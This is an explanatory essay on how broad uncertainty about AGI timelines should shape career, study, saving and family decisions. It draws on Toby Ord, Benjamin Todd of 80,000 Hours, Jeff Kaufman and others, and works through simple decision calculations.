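In *Broad Timelines*, which the research group Forethought published in March 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates instead of asking whether timelines are short or long. Ord, who also wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, forecast "transformative AI", by which he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this milestone because most plans need to have produced results by roughly that point.

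His first argument is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. When equally informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. Anyone who gives a narrow range of dates is assuming that this almost never happens.

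His second argument is that many of the experts themselves have broad forecasts. Ord took Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for AGI, in the AI Futures Project's strict sense. Its most likely year was 2028 and its median was 2030, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Divided by American presidential terms, it gave:

- 28% to the current term, which ends in January 2029
- 35% to the next term
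- 13% to the one after that
- 24% to all later terms

A policymaker who heard only "2030" would probably prepare for the next term and neglect the other 65% of the probability. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" understates how informative such a forecast is, but is still a better summary than "four years".

The argument from disagreement is strongest when the people who disagree are equally well informed and have seen the same evidence, but some of the surveys Ord used date from 2022 and 2023. Kokotajlo's dates have also moved earlier since March, so the shares above are out of date. But a broad forecast can still have a high peak in the next few years, and informed people still disagreed after the evidence of late 2026.

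Opinions also change quickly, which is another reason for breadth. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened, but the mood reversed before he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Anyone who rewrote their plans with each shift in mood would have done so twice in about a year.

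### Hedging, betting and slow projects

Ord uses "hedging" to mean giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if AGI came early. "Betting" means acting as if it will come early. He thinks governments do far too little hedging, while people who already work on AI risk may have moved from hedging to betting. He also warns officials against using uncertainty as permission to assume whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Nor does he think officials should wait until the date is clear, because by then only crude responses will be left.

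If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as when Ord wrote. If it arrives in 2035, a bursting bubble may have destroyed today's leading companies, and export controls may have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own. Unemployment may be in double digits, which would make much stricter regulation possible. People who warned about AI may have lost credibility after so many years without the changes they described. Ord concludes that people should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now, and more open to ideas that could not work in today's politics.

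Slow projects also become more attractive. Ord estimates that it takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish a book and for readers to respond enough for it to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1-in-5 chance of arriving within five years, so even if a book that comes too late is worthless, writing one keeps about 80% of its expected value. He once thought there was no time to write another book, but now thinks he overestimated how strong that argument was.

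In general, if q is the chance that AGI arrives before a slow project produces results, the project needs to be more than 1/(1 − q) times as valuable as the quick alternative. At Ord's 20% that is 1.25 times, at 50% it is twice, and at 80% it is five times. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a slow project can still be the right choice when the chance of early AGI is fairly high. However, the calculation overstates the value of slow projects, because it counts a book's full value even if AGI arrives in the sixth year, when the book has had little time to influence anyone. Ord also acknowledges that work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so delaying it loses value even if AGI comes late. After allowing for all this, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose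 it about half the time.

### Does an early date deserve extra weight?

The most substantial objection in the comments on Ord's essay came from a reader who accepted that AGI could arrive across a wide range of dates but thought most people should focus on short timelines anyway. The reader argued that work on short timelines has more leverage because fewer people are doing it, the risks are greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present. Such work also tends to remain useful if AGI comes late, the reader added, while work designed for late AGI is less useful if AGI comes early. The reader put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

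Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) partly answers this question by comparing worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. More time lets people accumulate money, knowledge and trained researchers. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large after eight years. The paper also estimates that a future in which humanity avoids an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands.

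On those numbers, and leaving aside how likely each scenario is, a person should favour the early scenario only if they could reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in it as in a later one. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, but that donors probably don't, because large sums take time to spend well. Forethought calls the note rough, and the note's estimate of the value of different futures is very speculative. Its more useful conclusion is that two people with the same forecast can have good reasons to act differently.

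Other readers objected that Ord's milestone combines events that could happen years apart. AI might put half of all workers permanently out of a job long before it could take over the world, or long after. Ord replied that he had found no precise definition that served the same purpose, and that people would still have to work out how a more measurable milestone related to the deadline they cared about. That is a fair defence for someone working on AI risk, but for someone choosing a profession, the relevant date may be when AI can do that job, which could be much earlier or later than Ord's milestone.

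Another reader doubted that the AI safety community was hedging well, because much of its research would not be finished in time if AGI came soon. This reader argued that a serious hedge would include more effort to slow AI development.

### One person's plan and everybody's

Ord restated his views in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July 2026 and published in August. His median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than 100 years away, and he could not rule out its arriving within nine months. He expected a longer wait partly because there are limits on how fast computing power can keep growing, and because recent progress has been concentrated in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. He also suggested that even a superintelligent AI might begin like a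 brilliant graduate, without the experience and relationships that senior jobs require. Acquiring them might take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

Ord gave the interview before METR investigated Anthropic. The acceleration METR found is a reason to give early dates more weight than he did in July, particularly for the automation of AI research.

Ord told Wiblin that the community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible date, and that individuals don't each need to hedge against all of them. People should specialise according to their opportunities. Someone who can do something useful now should do it, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AGI might come first. He thinks people put too much weight on how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. That feeling doesn't show that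 the decision was wrong given what they knew. In the invented example, the PhD is the best choice when the chance of "soon" is 10%, even though it is the choice the person would regret most if AGI did come soon.

This reasoning suits work done to benefit others, where one person's wasted decade matters less if someone else prepared for the right date. It suits personal decisions less well, because someone else's good luck doesn't make up for a person's own lost savings or the children they didn't have. So titotal's warning against plans that could backfire badly applies more strongly to personal decisions.

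## What should change in work, study and money?

Short timelines are a better reason to change one's work than to overhaul one's private life. Someone who wants to reduce the risks of AI has to act before AGI arrives, whereas savings and family plans have to work in any future the person survives. Whether students should finish their degree depends mostly on how much of it is left and what they would do instead.

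### What the AI 2027 team tells readers

AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* asks readers to act with "urgency but not certainty". It tells them to avoid extreme uncooperative actions and anything that seems very bad by common-sense ethical standards, however close AGI may be. It also suggests that people who can't contribute now consider preparing to contribute later, since AGI may well arrive after 2027.

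The team recommends several kinds of work:

- researching and forecasting AI policy, and campaigning for good policies
- finding ways to align and control AI, and testing what it can do
- building AI tools that help people make decisions and cooperate
- explaining AI to the public, including through journalism
- protecting AI models and research secrets from theft
- running AI safety organisations

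People with other jobs can write about AI, talk to friends and family, join organised campaigns, start a student club or donate. One reader commented that they volunteered for PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, while keeping an unrelated job. They said they had lobbied state and federal officials, and that their representative's office told them their repeated calls and emails had made a difference.

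All of this is advice on how to help humanity avoid a catastrophe. It includes nothing about pensions, degrees or children.

### Moving into work on AI risk

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that helps people find careers that do a lot of good. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and in April 2025 it decided to concentrate on AGI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives two main reasons: AGI could arrive soon, and people still have a chance to influence it before laws and norms are settled. The organisation planned to keep its older articles online but produce little new material on other problems. It admitted that it was "taking a bet" and said not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

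The announcement originally referred to "AGI by 2030". In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. It kept the strategy, which evidently didn't depend on the earlier date.

Its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three possible timelines for AGI in an interview recorded in May 2026, *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026). By AGI he meant roughly an AI that can do almost any job people can do remotely.

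| Timeline | What happens | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI automates AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows in about 2030, or even 2028 or 2029 | Using the skills and contacts one already has |
| Medium | Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay automated AI research until the early 2030s | Spending a few years building skills and seniority |
| Slow | Current methods stop working well, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades | Long training and trying out several careers |

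METR's later findings at Anthropic make the fast timeline more likely than it looked in May.

Todd accepted that work aimed at an early AGI may have more leverage, but most people will be able to help more in a few years than they can now. He concluded that people should, on average, plan for a date slightly later than the fast timeline.

The balance depends on career stage. According to 80,000 Hours' transcript, Todd thought someone who had spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. The senior official would gain little from more preparation, so they should focus on the fast timeline. The graduate can do little immediately and should usually aim for the medium one.

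That comparison overstates the value of preparation, because many graduates who enter government never become influential. Suppose one in five becomes ten times as useful and the rest twice as useful. On average, they become 3.6 times as useful, which is still a good reason to prepare but much less than 10 or 100 times.

An earlier primer by Todd, 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, suggests that spending a year to become 30% more effective is probably worthwhile. Todd expected useful opportunities to last between 4 and 15 years, since they would continue for a while after AGI arrived. Someone with T years left can start now and do T years' worth of work, or prepare for a year and do 1.3(T − 1) years' worth. Preparing is better if T is more than about 4.3. With 4 years left, it yields slightly less work (3.9 years' worth against 4), but with 15 years left it yields clearly more (18.2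 against 15). The case for preparing is stronger if the most important work comes late, as Todd expects. His rule of thumb is that people under 24 should mostly build skills, people over 30 should mostly use the ones they have, and those in between could do either.

For someone ready to move, Todd recommends the following route, which he says can take a few months:

1. Learn the main problems, organisations and views on timelines, through a reading list and an introductory course. The primer suggests 20–200 hours of reading and meeting people.
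2. Choose a broad type of work, such as operations, communications, policy or technical research.
3. Ask people at relevant organisations how someone with one's skills could help, and what would make one the best candidate in three months.
4. Apply widely, both for jobs and for fellowships lasting from three months to two years.
5. Use any spare time to produce a piece of real work to show employers.

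Someone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere and try again. Todd says many organisations are short of managers, accountants and communicators as well as researchers. He also says many of the jobs are very competitive, and he gives no figure for how many people succeed this way. 80,000 Hours exists to steer people towards such work, so its readers will probably hear more about people who succeeded than about those who didn't.

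However, Todd thinks five years spent learning about AI probably won't set anyone back, because they can usually return to their previous career. He also tells everyone to have a backup plan in case AGI comes much later. People who stay in their current jobs can donate or help build political support for a pause. Todd says METR, for example, could use more money because it had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two per quarter.

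### Which skills will gain value?

Todd thinks unemployment of around 10% is quite likely, but he also thinks technologists are too quick to predict mass unemployment. When a machine does part of a job, workers produce more, and employers may want more of them. The number of radiologists, for example, has risen. Radiologists spend about a third of their time analysing images, so even if AI did this instantly, they would work only 1.5 times as fast. Todd puts the actual gain at 20–30%.

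Automation can increase employment in a job before reducing it, as it did for bank tellers. Cash machines halved the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Total teller employment rose for 20 years, then fell a lot once customers could bank on their phones.

Todd expects a skill to gain value if:

- AI struggles to do the last part of it
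- it becomes more useful as AI improves, as reviewing AI-written code has
- people would buy much more of the result if it were cheaper, as with healthcare or travel but probably not tax returns
- other workers can't learn it quickly

Waiting tables at an expensive restaurant may be hard to automate, but many people could learn to do it, which limits how fast wages can rise. Electricians who work on data centres in Virginia have already had large pay rises, because there are too few of them and training more takes time.

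A skill's current value matters too. Todd wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to retrain as a plumber, because consulting pays so much more that plumbers' wages may take a long time to catch up. He would instead suggest office work that involves more management, social skill or messy problems. For someone already torn between college and a trade, AI strengthens the case for the trade.

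Todd's general advice is to do whatever is most valuable now and switch when that changes. But the change could be sudden. If AI can do 0.5% of a job and improves eightfold each year, it can do 4% after one year, 32% after two and everything after three. Workers would see little warning in employment figures. Todd accepts this and counts the ability to learn quickly and change direction among the skills that will gain value.

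The long-run outlook for workers depends on whether AI can eventually do every task. In a model by Epoch AI, full automation raises wages tenfold before they crash. If AI can never do the last 1% of tasks, everyone works on those tasks and wages keep rising. Todd doesn't know which is more likely, so a young worker can't sensibly choose a career based on how safe it will be in 40 years.

### Finishing, pausing or leaving a degree

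Nikola Jurković, who co-wrote AI 2027's timelines forecast, has argued for leaving college. Briefly's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* reports his argument that if AI automates people's careers by the end of the decade, each year in college is "one year subtracted from your short career".

The strength of this argument depends on how much of the degree is left. If a student has T years of useful work ahead and the degree takes k more years, finishing is worthwhile only if it makes them more than T/(T − k) times as effective. With five years ahead, a student with one year left needs a gain of 25%, but one with three years left would have to become 2.5 times as effective. With a 40-year career ahead, three more years of study need a gain of about 8%. Two students who agree about AGI can therefore reasonably make different choices if one is closer to finishing.

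Whether students should leave college also depends on what they would do instead. Alice Blair, who entered MIT in 2023, told *Forbes* that she worried she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". She has since become a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and doesn't intend to resume her degree, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. Fear of dying before graduation isn't enough reason to leave, since leaving doesn't make anyone safer. Blair found a job working on the problem, but most students can't count on that.

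Todd's primer lists finishing college among the useful detours. Employers may even come to value degrees more, because AI could make it harder to tell applicants apart with a test. Computer science students have good reason to worry about entry-level programming jobs, but dropping out would leave them competing for the same jobs without a degree. They could change subject or learn something that complements coding.

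A leave of absence is often the best choice for a student with a good offer. Some of the fellowships that Todd recommends last only a few months, and many universities will hold a place for a year or more. The student should first check the time limit and any effect on funding or a visa. Someone who drops out may have to reapply and may find it harder to return after several years of earning. Staying to finish the degree could mean missing a chance to help before AGI arrives, though few students in their first years have such a chance.

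### Saving, spending and investing

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, has explained why he plans for AI at work but mostly ignores it at home. He thought AI could bring serious changes within two to five years and make it easier to design dangerous pathogens, so he wanted a detection system in place quickly. But he still saves for retirement, books dance gigs a year or more ahead and is raising his children for a world much like the recent past.

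He reasons that extremely capable AI would probably turn out either very well or very badly. If everyone becomes rich or dies, his savings will hardly matter. His private choices matter most if AI changes the world only about as much as the internet did, so he plans for that.

This is a good argument for saving, but it gives little weight to a future in which AI takes people's jobs and governments don't share the gains. Savings would matter even more in that case, particularly money people could withdraw before retirement. Kaufman is wary of tying money up. He thinks buying solar panels may have been a mistake, and that he might prefer renting if he didn't already own a home.

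Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same two extremes. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) advises readers to "take the Italy trip" because if AGI goes well, they'll be much richer later and the money will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. It concludes that people in their thirties or younger should usually prefer spending a dollar now to spending it after 2050. *Rational retirement plans* goes further and argues that money saved for 20 years or more will return almost nothing. Both conclusions depend on AGI coming in time and on ordinary people sharing in the wealth. Spending on a holiday is reasonable given that possibility, but not saving for retirement is much riskier.

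*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes a compromise in which you estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before you retire, and save that percentage of what you would otherwise save. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that it arrives first would save 40% of the usual amount.

That is probably too little, because people could still need their savings after transformative AI arrives. If they do in a third of the cases where it arrives, the chance of needing the money is 60%, not 40%. People should also cut their savings by a smaller percentage than the chance that they won't need them, because being poor in old age is much worse than having slightly less to spend now.

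A simple model shows the size of this effect. Suppose someone works for 40 years, is retired for 20 and earns no interest, and that a 1% rise in spending is worth the same to them at any income. If p is the chance of needing the savings, the best share of income to save is p/(2 + p), which is 33% when p is 1 and 23% when p is 0.6. So when p is 0.6, this person should save about 70% of the usual amount, not 40%. The post's rough calculations also suggested saving somewhat more than its rule implies.

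A computer science undergraduate who commented on that post planned to buy AI shares as insurance against losing work to AI, and thought they could return a thousandfold. Someone replied that the plan was reasonable but suggested some diversification. The insurance works only if the chosen companies make the profits, shareholders get to keep them and the share price doesn't already reflect them. Kaufman suspects that markets underestimate AI but hasn't invested on that basis because he finds it hard to pick winners. A broad index fund already includes many of the large companies involved. The columnist Allison Schrager, an optimist about AI, says in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026) that she bets on it this way. Employees of AI companies have an extra reason not to buy more AI shares, since they could lose their jobs and their savings in the same crash.

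Some people avoid retirement accounts because they want access to their money. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, gave that reason for not paying into his 401(k), an American workplace pension, in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). A comment on *No one in my org puts money in their pension* points out that these accounts are less restrictive than they sound. People with a Roth 401(k), which is funded from taxed income, can often move the money to another account and withdraw their contributions without further tax. Money in the account is also harder for creditors to seize. But people who withdraw investment gains early usually pay income tax and a 10% penalty on them, which is costly if the account has grown a lot. An employer's contribution can outweigh the penalty. If the employer adds $50 to every $100, a 10% penalty on the whole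 $150 still leaves $135 before tax.

People who stop saving for retirement for a while can catch up, but doing so is expensive. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a podcast by *The Atlantic* that he hadn't paid into his 401(k) for a decade. Soares thinks AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity within ten years. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, someone who skips saving $5,000 a year from age 30 to 40 will have about $213,000 less at 65. To catch up, they would have to save almost $4,500 a year more than planned from age 40.

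Such people are probably rare. After Elon Musk said in January 2026 that AI would make retirement saving irrelevant, *Business Insider* asked its newsletter readers whether they would stop. About 94% of the roughly 200 who replied said they would keep saving, according to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*. The readers chose whether to reply, so the poll can't show how the wider public behaves. *Business Insider* also asked seven finance and AI experts, all of whom advised people to keep contributing, according to Briefly's *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?*.

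### Children and health

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* also tells readers not to rush into having children, because it predicts that fertility medicine in the 2030s will make pregnancy in one's forties about as routine as in one's thirties today. This is risky advice for anyone who wants children, since they may never be able to have them if the medicine comes ten years late. The advice makes more sense as a warning against settling for the wrong partner, which is partly the post's point. Kaufman thinks the prospect of AGI could justify having children either later or earlier, depending on why someone wants them.

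The same forecast leads people to opposite conclusions about their health. Yanni asked on the forum LessWrong what people had changed because they expected AGI soon, and gave starting smoking and no longer wearing sunscreen as possible examples. *Eleven Practical Ways* argues for more caution, because anyone who survives until AGI transforms medicine could live much longer than people do now. Caution is also the better choice if AGI comes late.

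An Anthropic employee who moved across the Pacific in 2021 to join the company replied to Yanni that almost nothing on the list was worth the risk. Someone who was wrong only about the timing could still "have a remarkably bad time". The employee made an exception for spending more time with family and friends, which is worth doing whenever AGI arrives.

### People who have changed careers

More people have changed careers because of AI in general than because of AGI. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) collects several cases from newspapers. On 6 November 2026, *The Guardian* reported on American office workers who left established careers because they expected AI to erode them. One software engineer joined the police, saying AI had taken much of the thinking and fun out of coding and corporate work no longer felt secure. Vanessa Hsia, 30, left public relations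 to study comparative literature, though burnout also played a part. In Canada, *The Globe and Mail* interviewed Jim O'Quinn, 54, who gave up graphic design in 2023 and started a personal-training business.

Most of them were reacting to AI's existing effects on their work, and none needed a forecast of superintelligence to do so. Journalists look for striking examples, so such cases don't show how common the behaviour is. The wider job figures are less alarming. *The Economist* estimated in September that AI had created about a million American jobs since mid-2023, while employers had attributed about 200,000 layoffs to it.

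There is better evidence about older workers. Boston College researchers found that people over 55 in jobs exposed to AI were leaving those jobs more often than before ChatGPT, according to *AI may be nudging some older workers into early retirement, study finds* (Diamant, 2026). The researchers classified workers by their jobs, not their beliefs, so they can't tell how many left because they expected AGI.
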